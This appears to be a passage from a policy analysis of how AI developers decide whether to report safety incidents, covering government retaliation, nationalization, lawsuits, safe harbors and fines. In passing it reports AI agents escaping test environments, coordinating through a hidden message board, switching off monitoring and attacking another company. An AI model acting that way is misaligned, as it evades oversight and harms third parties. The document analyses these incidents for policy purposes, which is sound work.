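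On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. The department then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in its work. The administration had never applied such a label to an American company.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. The majority found that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to prevent national-security work that the department considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

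The dispute was about terms of use, so it is not an example of a government punishing a safety report. Sacks also denied that it had anything to do with the June directive. But the appeals court's reasoning could affect what developers tell the military. Any developer can retrain its model to refuse certain tasks, and a careful one will admit that it can't fully predict when the model will refuse. After this ruling, a lawyer might advise a company to say as little as possible about either subject, even though a military planning to rely on the model needs to know about both.

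### What the government can lawfully do

The Constitution gives developers considerable protection against outright seizure. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave Truman the power to do this. A president who tried to seize an AI company by executive order alone would face the same objection.

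*Youngstown* limits a president much less when the president can cite a statute. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that Congress renews periodically, lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them first when necessary for national defense. Congress let the act's original power to requisition property lapse in 1953. Nobody has settled whether the government could use the remaining powers to make a developer supply a model without its usual safeguards. The act can also support demands for information. President Biden relied on it in 2023 for the reporting duty that President Trump later revoked.

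Export controls have been the fastest tool so far. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The department also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so the directive covered Anthropic's own employees.

The letter's legal basis is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in specific countries, such as Russia and China, but applied to foreigners everywhere. In addition, the rules on exports inside the country cover only the "release" of technology, and someone who sends Fable a question never sees its weights or code. The government could reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by collecting enough of its answers.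 In Lawfare, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein found the export-control theory at least plausible on its face, unlike the supply-chain label.

A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on June 23, a week before the government lifted it. A developer in Anthropic's position can't rely much on a good legal argument, because the government can remove its product the same day and a court may take months to rule.

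The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is the clearest example of how disclosing something to the government can trigger a restriction. The patent office lets defense agencies inspect applications that might affect national security. If an agency concludes that publishing an invention would be harmful, the patent office must order the applicant to keep it secret and withhold the patent while the order lasts. Orders last up to a year, but agencies can have them renewed, and thousands are in force. Someone who deliberately breaks one can lose the invention and go to prison for up to two years. The law allows compensation, but the applicant has to prove the damage.

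A developer can avoid this risk by not applying for a patent, and AI companies already rely mostly on trade secrets. The act therefore gives them one more reason not to patent a training method. Because these orders apply to patent applications, they don't give developers a reason to hold back an incident report.

### Government ownership

Two proposals made government ownership of AI companies a political issue in 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. The government would use its votes and board seats to block decisions it considered harmful and promote those it considered beneficial, according to *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026). President Trump suggested a "partnership" in which the public would receive "pieces" of the major AI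 companies. He gave few details, but his administration had already acquired stakes in more than 20 companies in various industries.

The legal scholar Ilya Somin argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* that Sanders's plan violates the Takings Clause, which also protects trade secrets. Stock is private property, so the government must pay for it, even if it calls the seizure a tax or takes only half. The Supreme Court has found a taking even when New York made a landlord give up a small part of a roof for a cable box.

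If Somin is right, Congress could still buy the shares, but the price would be a serious obstacle. Anthropic's valuation in June was $965 billion, so half of that company alone would have cost about $480 billion.

Somin considers the administration's approach less obviously unconstitutional because it relies on pressure and subsidies. For the same reason, it seems the more realistic threat. Huddleston and DeHaven note that a "voluntary" deal would not be on market terms when the buyer also controls federal contracts, antitrust enforcement and data center permits.

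Withholding safety reports would do little to prevent either plan. Sanders argues that AI companies built their products from humanity's collective knowledge and that the public should share the wealth, an argument that doesn't depend on confidential test results. Findings about how fast a company is improving its models may be an exception. Officials who had read them would know more about the company's prospects than outside investors do, and could use that knowledge in bargaining for a stake. A developer might then want to play down the research speedup that safety officials most need to hear about.

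Government ownership would also change how officials respond to bad news. Huddleston and DeHaven warn that a regulator may hesitate to enforce rules that lower the value of a company the government partly owns. Developers could become more candid because they would have less to lose, but their reports would also achieve less.

### Reports as evidence in court

Developers may fear that their own figures will be used against them in lawsuits. California's recent complaint against OpenAI, for example, uses the company's count of containment failures. A report also shows that a developer knew about a danger by a certain date. If a similar accident later hurts someone, the victim can argue that the company had been warned and did too little.

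Staying silent gives a developer limited protection from lawsuits, because courts can order it to hand over logs, messages and internal reports, which usually exist whether or not the government received a copy. A jury may also think worse of a company that knew about a problem and told nobody. A report to the government adds most to a developer's legal exposure when it contains judgments not written down elsewhere, such as who was at fault, whether a safeguard was adequate or how much worse the accident could have been.

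Fear of lawsuits gives a developer's lawyers a reason to report an incident's date and basic facts but leave out the explanation. The short American incident forms can be filled in this way, but a European report would be incomplete because it must give the root cause. The temptation may be strongest in Illinois, where the reports will also go to an attorney general who can sue.

### Why a developer might want officials to know

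Disclosure can also benefit a developer. Intelligence agencies know more than any company about how foreign states steal secrets, and they can warn a developer about a particular threat. Favorable government test results also help with customers. After the June negotiations, Anthropic could write that researchers at the federal testing center considered its safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The company promised the government early access to future models, quick notice of significant jailbreaks and computing power for joint research. It made some of these promises to get its models back, but it had worked with federal testers for nearly two years before the directive.

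Government contracts are probably a weaker motive for the largest companies. Anthropic gave up $200 million, about 0.02% of its valuation three months later, rather than accept the Defense Department's terms. It lost more by being barred from all of the department's contractors.

A developer may also welcome rules that bind its rivals, because safeguards and delays that would ruin it if it acted alone may be bearable if everyone must accept them. On June 10, two days before the directive, Anthropic called for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). It repeated this call while complying with the directive, but said the power should come from a statute and follow a transparent process based on technical facts. A company that wants such a law has a reason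 to show officials why it is needed.

Sacks had accused Anthropic the previous October of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it exaggerated dangers to get rules that would suit it. Anthropic's losses in June count against this, since an exaggerated danger had become very expensive for it. Still, a developer may overstate a risk if it hopes for strict rules or understate it if it fears them, and officials may not know which kind of developer they are dealing with.

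On November 30, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both argued for limits on their own industry. Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text) of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new model for research on making models more capable. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days.

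Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The developers would revise these limits over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before exceeding each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

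Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures on that measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). No law required him to disclose them, and the prospect of a shared limit prompted him to do so. Kaplan also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Gaming would become more tempting once the limits were binding, because whether a company had to stop would then depend on its score. Limits that developers agree to can therefore create a ratchet effect of their own. A system like OpenAI's would need someone outside the company to do the measuring.

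### Which disclosures suffer most

Developers have better grounds to fear restrictions than lawsuits or nationalization, but how this fear affects disclosure depends on who else could find the same flaw. Suppose, using invented figures, that officials suspend a model in 5% of cases when the developer reports a flaw with a fix, and in 20% of cases when they hear about the flaw from someone else. Reporting is then less likely to lead to suspension whenever the chance of someone else telling them is above 25% (5% divided by 20%).

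A jailbreak in a public model easily passes that test, because millions of people can look for one, and in Anthropic's case Amazon already had it. A developer that understood these odds would report such flaws quickly. But if staff notice an ability in a model still in internal use, there may be only a 5% chance that officials learn of it another way. Staying silent then carries a 1% risk of suspension, compared with 5% for reporting, so a developer that cared only about avoiding restrictions would say nothing. Officials are therefore least likely to hear about the models they can't examine themselves.

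Thresholds also give developers a reason to understate what their models can do. The official who spoke to Axios in June also said that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. A developer whose next model is about as capable as Mythos would therefore gain a great deal if officials believed the model was slightly weaker. Because developers run many tests, it could give that impression without lying by emphasizing the ones on which the model did worse. Anthropic's public wording about its research speedup, "not yet by a factor of 2", suggests how this shading might look.

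Secrecy about the government's reasons makes both problems worse. Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick in a June 18 letter what "principled distinctions, if any" his department was drawing between advanced models. A developer that doesn't know which findings lead to a shutdown may treat every serious finding as though it could. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route. That threat gives developers a good reason to submit a model for testing before release, but much less reason to be candid about what they already know, because a company can hand over its model and keep its most worrying observations to itself.

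Disclosing a finding is especially risky for a developer in the week before a launch, because officials can ask for a delay before any customer has the product. The developer might prefer to launch first, expecting that no government would withdraw something that hundreds of millions of people were using. That expectation has been much less safe since June 12.

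## Safe harbors for developers that report promptly

A government can reduce these fears by promising in advance to treat developers better if they report promptly. People call many such promises safe harbors, but they work in four different ways:

- Lower penalties: the authority reduces or waives the fine for a violation that a company reports itself. This helps a developer that fears a fine for what happened.
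- Immunity from liability: some or all of the people who could have sued over the reported event no longer can. This helps with the fear of lawsuits, including those brought by victims.
- Use restrictions: officials may read the report but may not use it for certain purposes, such as suing the company that made it. They can still use other evidence of the same event. This helps a developer that is afraid of writing the evidence against itself.
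- Anonymity: officials or the public learn what happened but not which company was involved. This helps a developer that fears for its reputation or expects hostile officials to single it out.

None of these safe harbors prevents leaks. They also do little to reassure a developer that expects the government to suspend its model. Officials could promise never to restrict a model because of its developer's own report, but they would then have to leave the model running even if the report showed that it was helping someone build a weapon.

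### Kaplow and Shavell's bargain

The economic case for lower penalties comes from Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose a violation carries a $100 million penalty and the government detects 20% of violations. A company that breaks the rule and keeps quiet will pay $20 million on average. If the penalty for companies that report themselves is slightly lower than that, say $19.9 million, they save money by reporting.

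Deterrence hardly changes, because breaking the rule still costs almost $20 million. But the government learns much more. If ten companies commit the violation and none reports it, the government catches two on average, collects $200 million and never hears about the other eight. With the lower penalty, all ten report and the government collects $199 million.

Kaplow and Shavell identify two other benefits. Investigators don't have to spend money finding companies that have already come forward, and companies that dislike risk are better off paying a known amount than facing a possible $100 million loss. The government still has to look for companies that stay silent, because the offer is only attractive to a company that might otherwise be caught.

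That 20% is hard to apply to AI developers because each developer decides using its own estimate of the chance of detection, which might be 90% for an attack on another company and 5% for a strange result in its own logs. At 5%, staying silent costs only $5 million on average, so the developer won't pay $19.9 million to report. Charging everyone $4.9 million would get these events reported too, but companies with a 20% chance of being caught would then pay about a quarter of what they used to expect. The government could instead charge less for events that are hard to detect, but that would give the biggest discounts to developers with the worst logs.

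The bargain also fails if a report brings large enough costs besides the fine. Suppose that exposure, whether through a report or an investigation, also leads to $30 million in lawsuits. Silence then has an expected cost of 20% of $130 million, or $26 million. Reporting costs $30 million even if the government waives the fine, so the company stays silent.

Kaplow and Shavell also assume that companies know what they have done, but a developer may have to search to find out. If the search costs $2 million, a developer that is sure it would find a violation pays a total of $21.9 million to search and report, but expects to pay $20 million if it does neither. The lower penalty for reporting would have to be under $18 million to make searching worthwhile.

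Finally, lower penalties reward a developer for reporting only if it has committed a violation. SB 53 penalizes failures to report, false statements and departures from the developer's own published framework. It does not fine a developer because its agent escaped from a test environment, so a developer that followed its framework and still had an accident has no fine to reduce.

### What pilots get for reporting

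The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began a reporting program in 1975 to learn about mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. Pilots had a reason to keep quiet, because the FAA can suspend their licenses. So the FAA arranged for NASA to receive the reports through what is now the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

Under the procedure described in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), each report has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which NASA's staff can use to ask questions. They then stamp the strip with the time and return it as proof of filing, without keeping a copy. They remove anything else that could identify the people involved before sharing what they have learned. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. The staff know the work well. NASA says they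 include active and retired pilots and retired controllers and mechanics.

The program combines anonymity with a use restriction and a lower penalty. The FAA may not use a report, or information derived from it, to take action against anyone. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it can still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot meets these conditions:

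- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known about it.

NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names of the people who filed them. Its reporting program is therefore best suited to near misses, which the state AI laws mostly leave out.

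The protection used to be broader. By the late 1970s the FAA believed it could not enforce its rules properly because of what its administrator, Langhorne Bond, called "blanket immunity". People in aviation reacted badly when he proposed to cut it back, and he modified the plan. Legislators writing AI laws could expect similar resistance if they granted broad immunity and later tried to narrow it.

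### The EPA's Audit Policy

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers companies something closer to Kaplow and Shavell's bargain. Under its Audit Policy, which dates from 1995, a company can avoid the entire punitive part of a fine if it finds a violation through its own regular checks, tells the agency within 21 days and corrects the problem, normally within 60 days. If it found the violation without such checks, the punitive part falls by 75%. The EPA can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. The policy excludes repeat violations, violations that caused serious harm and violations found through monitoring that the law required.

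Companies that used the policy seem to have behaved better afterwards. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. They also found that regulators took self-reporting as a sign that a company was policing itself well, and moved enforcement resources elsewhere. They concluded that the companies' improvement justified this leniency.

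In an earlier, less encouraging version of the study, Toffel and Short found strong evidence of improvement among facilities with clean records but none among those with worse histories. Companies also chose whether to disclose, so some of the improvement may reflect the kind of company that volunteers. A regulator that relaxed its scrutiny of every AI developer that disclosed a problem could therefore make a serious mistake about one with a poor record.

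Companies using the policy mostly disclosed minor violations. Reporting violations, such as a missing form, made up a larger share of their disclosures than of the violations regulators found through ordinary enforcement. Companies could have withheld expensive violations because disclosing them was a bad deal, but it is also possible that serious cases did not qualify or that companies' own checks mostly find small problems. An AI program with the same pattern would receive many reports of late summaries and few of agents that had switched off their monitoring, though its annual statistics might still look good.

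Researchers disagree about whether enforcement encourages companies to come forward. Short and Toffel found in separate work that regulators had to devote substantial resources to enforcement before companies would take part. That fits Kaplow and Shavell's model, in which a company that doesn't fear detection has no reason to confess. But other research on the Audit Policy found no evidence that inspections or enforcement actions made companies more likely to use it. That research also found that large companies used the policy more than small ones, which is mildly encouraging for AI because most of the developers concerned are large.

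### The 1991 chemical amnesty

The EPA had earlier made a one-time offer to get companies to report old information. The Toxic Substances Control Act requires chemical companies to tell the agency immediately when they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) explains that some companies had been wrongly discounting serious findings, such as tumors in animals, by weighing them against other evidence before deciding whether to report. AI developers could narrow their reports in the same way, by weighing one alarming test against ten reassuring ones and concluding that they had nothing to report.

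Some companies complained that the EPA's high penalties discouraged them from searching their old files. The law then allowed fines of up to $25,000 a day, so a single study reported a year late could in theory have cost about $9 million. Under the amnesty, a company paid $15,000 for each late study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million. In return, the EPA gave up all other civil penalties for reporting those studies late. The original terms gave companies three months to sign up and about six more to search their files.

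The terms discouraged companies from reporting only some of their studies. A company reached the $1 million cap with 67 human studies or 167 others, and could then submit more at no extra charge. If it withheld a study that the agency later decided it should have reported, it faced the ordinary penalties, so when in doubt it was safer to pay $6,000 and report the study. A company official with authority to settle claims also had to certify that the final report was complete. The EPA warned that it would actively pursue companies that did not take part.

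The agency had to drop its original demand that companies agree every study they submitted was a violation, which could have helped anyone suing them. Under the revised terms of April 1991, republished by EPA (2015), a company "neither admits nor denies" a violation but still pays a penalty.

Companies turned in more than 10,000 studies and reports under the amnesty, which is the best evidence here that lower penalties can bring out information a government would otherwise have missed. It also shows how little the duty to report immediately had achieved on its own. But if the EPA's later allegations were correct, DuPont still did not turn in its 1981 finding about PFOA and pregnancy.

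An amnesty for AI incidents could be useful in January 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws take effect. Developers have enormous archives of their agents' activity, and Anthropic found its January 2026 incident only by going back through its own. But most old incidents broke no reporting law, so developers would probably need limits on how governments can use their reports more than they would need reduced fines. Governments would also have to offer the amnesty only once, because a developer that expected another in five years could wait for it.

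### CIRCIA

Congress combined a reporting duty with several protections in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). Once the necessary rule takes effect, organizations in sectors such as energy and finance will have to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that they have occurred. They will have 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* sets out what they get in return:

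- Federal, state and local governments may not regulate a company, or take enforcement action against it, using information they obtained solely through its report.
- Nobody can sue a company solely for submitting a report.
- Courts and regulators may not accept the report as evidence, and the company's opponents can't demand a copy. The same applies to drafts and messages that the company created only to prepare it.

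Reports are also exempt from public-records laws. The company's ordinary logs and emails can still be used as evidence, so the act protects the report far more than the conduct it describes. Federal officials may use reports to respond to threats and to prosecute crimes arising from the incident, and the reports can also inform new cybersecurity rules.

The restriction on regulators does not apply to an agency that lets companies meet the agency's own reporting requirement by reporting to CISA. The three state AI laws similarly let a state accept compliance with a designated federal standard in place of its own. If Congress copied CIRCIA's wording for AI, a developer that filed one federal report to satisfy California as well might therefore lose its protection against California.

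*Noncompliance with required reporting*, a section of the U.S. Code, lets CISA ask a company that hasn't reported for the information directly. If that fails, CISA can issue a subpoena and pass what it obtains to prosecutors or regulators. But answers to the first request get the same protection as a report filed on time. A company that waits to be asked therefore loses little protection, so the act gives companies more reason to cooperate than to report promptly.

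Nobody knows yet how well the protections work under a mandatory system. Mascellino (2026) reported on November 10 in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that only federal civilian agencies had to report to CISA. The agency had missed an October 2025 deadline for the final CIRCIA rule, which went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still pending.

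CIRCIA was also designed mainly for victims, so in an attack like the one on Hugging Face, it would most naturally protect Hugging Face's report. An AI law would need to persuade OpenAI to report as well, and protecting the company whose agents did the damage is politically harder to justify.

### Where AI differs

Anonymity works for pilots because hundreds of thousands of people could have written any report. With so few AI developers, readers could often guess which one had a serious incident, and removing enough detail to prevent this would leave little to learn from. The anonymized, aggregated reports that Arnold and Llerena propose would therefore suit only common, minor failures, such as an agent using a password without permission.

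Anonymity could also work for a developer's staff, as it does for individual reporters in aviation. A large AI developer has thousands of employees, so an engineer could report a near miss to a neutral body that removes the engineer's name but keeps the company's. A developer that discloses its own violations is more like an airline than a pilot. Airlines do this through a different FAA program, in which a carrier that reports a violation promptly and fixes it usually avoids a civil penalty, but the FAA knows which carrier it is.

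No agency is an obvious choice for NASA's role. The federal testing center has the expertise, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which forced Fable offline in June. California comes a little closer, because its emergency office receives the reports and its attorney general brings the lawsuits, but SB 53 lets the office pass incident reports to other state agencies. Illinois sends incident reports directly to its attorney general.

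Serious AI incidents are also rare so far, which gives a new reporting program few chances to earn trust. Pilots have seen NASA keep its promises for decades, but developers would judge an AI reporting program by its first two or three cases, and one lawsuit based on a supposedly protected report could ruin it. On the other hand, there are so few developers that all of them would notice if the government treated the first honest report well.

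A more serious problem is that immunity could protect recklessness. The FAA's condition that a violation be inadvertent is fairly easy to apply to a pilot who misheard an instruction, but harder to apply to a company. OpenAI's responders found the agents' message board on June 27 and made a deliberate decision to advise that the test could continue. But nobody intended the attack that followed, so OpenAI could plausibly have called it inadvertent.

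A better condition would protect a developer from liability for what happened before it reported, but not for what it did once it knew. Suppose OpenAI had reported the message board to a government on June 27 under such a rule. It would have been protected for the agents' behavior up to that date, but fully liable if it continued the test and the agents then attacked someone, so reporting would have given it a reason to stop. However, a developer determined to continue might prefer not to report, since the report would prove that it knew of the danger.

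### Proposed AI safe harbors

Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones as long as reporting remains largely voluntary. A safe harbor could correct this, but most of the AI safe harbor proposals from 2025 and 2026 reward something other than prompt reporting to a government.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits over errors their products make when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use them. Developers would have to publish information about their models to qualify, and Hattingh notes that they could redact trade secrets only if these were unrelated to safety. They would have a weaker claim that the government had taken their property, because they would be disclosing in exchange for a benefit, as Monsanto did to register its pesticides.

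California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, proposed a defense in some injury lawsuits for developers certified by a private oversight body. SB 3444, a 2026 Illinois bill that OpenAI supported, proposed to shield developers from liability for catastrophic harm if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A Texas law in force since January 2026 protects companies from liability under it if they discover their own violations through testing or certain other means. This gives companies a reason to look for problems, but they don't have to tell the state what they find.

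A safe harbor can weaken a company's incentive to prevent harm if it reduces the penalty enough for those that confess. Suppose a $15 million safeguard would prevent the violation in Kaplow and Shavell's example. A developer that expects to pay $20 million for the violation will buy the safeguard, and it will still do so if confessing reduces the payment to $19.9 million. But if confessing brings full immunity, the developer can save $15 million by skipping the safeguard and confessing to the violation.

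The objection is therefore strong against immunity but weak against a penalty close to what the company would have expected to pay anyway. Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning also supports almost no discount for disasters. If the government has a 95% chance of finding out about an event, a company that reports it should still pay nearly $95 million. A government that wants to offer a bigger discount could follow the EPA and recover what the company saved, the $15 million in this example.

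Immunity from private lawsuits also makes victims pay for the information the government gets. If OpenAI had gained immunity by reporting the attack, Hugging Face would have had to bear its own losses. A government that thinks the information is worth that much could compensate the victims itself.

### Protecting the report but not the conduct

A use restriction avoids most of these problems. Suppose a state adopts the following rule, modeled on CIRCIA:

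- If a developer reports an incident within 72 hours, nobody may use the report, or drafts made only to prepare it, as evidence against the developer.
- Logs, messages, test results and employees' testimony remain available as evidence.
- Officials may use the report to warn people, inspect the developer or suspend a model.
- A developer that knowingly leaves out or misstates an important fact loses the protection.

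Suppose an engineer at an AI developer warns a manager on April 20 that a test network has an open connection to the internet. The manager lets the test continue. On May 4, AI agents escape through the connection and do $40 million of damage to a company that supplies software to hospitals. The developer reports this on May 6 and writes, "We were warned two weeks earlier and should have stopped the test." Officials tell the supplier, and it sues the developer.

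The supplier can't quote that sentence in court, but it can demand the developer's internal messages, find the April 20 warning, and question both the engineer and the manager. If this evidence proves the developer was negligent, the developer pays for the damage, just as it would without the rule.

Now suppose the supplier has a 50% chance of winning with the internal evidence alone and an 80% chance if it can also quote the confession. If the developer says nothing to the government, there is a 30% chance that the supplier finds out who was responsible, and it then has a 50% chance of winning. The developer's expected payments are:

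| What the developer does | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with the frank sentence | $32 million | $20 million |
| Reports without it | $20 million | At least $20 million, since it loses the protection |
| Says nothing | $6 million | $6 million |

Without the rule, the frank sentence would cost the developer $12 million, and any competent lawyer would delete it. The rule removes that cost and makes it risky to leave the sentence out, so the developer loses a strong reason to narrow or shade its report. The supplier loses little in practice, because the developer would never have written the sentence without the rule.

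The hardest choice is whether officials may use the report as a lead to other evidence. A state attorney general might read in it about a warning and then subpoena the message that contained the warning. CIRCIA restricts the use of information that a government obtained "solely" through a report, and lawyers could dispute whether that covers such a message. A ban on following leads would reassure developers but could make them almost impossible to prosecute. In 1990 an appeals court set aside Oliver North's Iran-Contra convictions because testimony he had given Congress under immunity might have influenced witnesses at his trial. For AI incidents, it seems better to let officials follow leads and bar them only from using the report itself as evidence, although developers would then have somewhat less reason to be frank.

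In the table, a use restriction makes a frank report cost no more than a guarded one, but saying nothing still costs $14 million less than either. With a 30% chance of discovery, the developer would report only if it expected being caught staying silent to cost about $47 million more.

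## Penalties, deadlines and clear duties to report

Fines under the new state laws would make up very little of that $47 million. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* bases the penalty for breaking SB 53 on severity, up to $1 million per violation. From January, the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Lawsuits and lost business could cost a developer far more, but only if someone finds out what it withheld. No penalty for failing to report applies unless the law required a report.

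### Fines and revenue

Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion between July and September 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is about $1 million every eight minutes.

| Law | Maximum fine | Time Anthropic needs to take in that much |
|---|---|---|
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation, for each defendant | About 1 second |
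| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | About 8 minutes, then 23 |
| EU AI Act | 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more | About 8 days |

Anthropic made an operating loss in that quarter, but $1 million is a small expense for a company of its size.

The European figure assumes revenue of about $50 billion for 2026, which would allow a fine of up to $1.5 billion in 2027. Revenue will probably be higher, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's annual revenue rate at about $81 billion by the end of October. Basing the limit on the previous year's revenue favors companies that grow quickly. CNBC's figures, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *Anthropic S-1*, show revenue up roughly 1,200% on the first nine months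 of 2025, so the limit for a fine in 2026 was far lower. The EU can also fine companies for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request from the Commission, so its penalties could apply to narrowing and shading as well as silence.

The Unfair Competition Law limits penalties to $2,500 per violation, but a court can count a very large number of violations. In 2022 an appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set $1,250 per violation, under this law and a related one on false advertising, and had counted individual brochures and other communications. The California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards, so the penalty could depend more on how the court counts misleading statements than on the number of incidents.

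SB 53 requires any company that trains a model above the computing threshold to report critical safety incidents, but its penalty section applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller companies that fail to report face no fine under that section. A larger developer that misses the 15-day deadline owes at most $1 million whether it reports a day late or a year late, so it has little financial reason to hurry once the deadline has passed. A daily fine would give it a reason to report sooner. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* lists a New York penalty of this kind, $1,000 a day for failing to file disclosures, but it would come to only $365,000 after a year.

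Both states had considered larger fines. Amendments meant to address opponents' concerns cut the maximum in California's SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). New York later lowered its limits, which had been $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even a $10 million fine would be less than Anthropic takes in every 80 minutes. Another California amendment probably did more damage. It limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that actually cause harm, so developers don't have to report many of the events that officials would most want to hear about early.

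### DuPont's settlement

The case against DuPont over the chemical PFOA shows how far an actual penalty can fall below the legal maximum. The EPA said DuPont had failed to report both the 1981 finding about a pregnant worker and its knowledge, by 1991, that the chemical had reached local drinking water at levels above the company's own guideline. At $25,000 a day, the penalty for withholding the 1981 finding for 20 years could in theory have exceeded $180 million. In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million and to spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects. The EPA described this as the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under a federal environmental law, but the total was less than 0.1% of DuPont's sales that year.

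The EPA learned of the 1981 finding in 2001, from a lawyer suing DuPont on behalf of people living near one of its plants. Neither the duty to report nor the 1991 amnesty had led DuPont to disclose it. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,550 lawsuits over PFOA. Those lawsuits were about contamination, and DuPont would have faced some of them even if it had reported promptly. The settlement cost about 65 times as much as the civil penalty, but the claims came so late that a manager deciding what to report in 1981 could easily have ignored them.

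### How officials find out

When an AI agent attacks another company, the victim is the most likely to report it, as Hugging Face showed. But victims can't report attacks they don't notice, and an event that stays on the developer's own computers has no outside victim. Although California lets members of the public file incident reports, the state's emergency office has to review only developers' reports, according to the Assembly committee's analysis.

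Employees often know much more, but SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains an internal software service and finds agents leaving each other messages on it might not qualify. Contractors aren't covered, because another amendment removed them. An older California law protects employees in general, but only if they reasonably believe their information shows a violation of the law. If a serious event falls outside SB 53's definitions, a developer that keeps quiet about it may not be breaking any law, so the older protection may not apply.

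Rivals and business partners can test a model once they have access to it, which is how Amazon found the flaw in Fable. They are much less likely to learn about a model used only internally, except from people who change jobs. Officials can subpoena internal records, but they usually need a reason to do so. California subpoenaed OpenAI 11 weeks after Hugging Face announced the breach.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a victim has a 50% chance of exposing an attack, an employee 10%, a rival 5% and a subpoena 10%. If these chances are independent, the attack has about a 62% chance of being exposed. For an internal event with no victim, the chance is about 23%. If reporting would cost the developer $50 million, it is cheaper than staying silent only if being caught would cost more than about $81 million for the attack or $217 million for the internal event.

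A government would probably do better to raise the 23% chance of discovery than to try to reach $217 million with much larger fines. It could, for example, protect every employee who reports a serious event or let officials inspect a developer's logs without waiting for an accident. A higher chance of discovery also makes the other consequences of exposure more likely, including lawsuits and lost contracts.

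### Joseph Sullivan's conviction

When a company is fined, its shareholders pay, and the manager who chose to stay silent may lose nothing. Personal liability means the manager can be punished too. Uber's former security chief, Joseph Sullivan, was convicted in 2022 of obstructing a Federal Trade Commission investigation by concealing a data breach.

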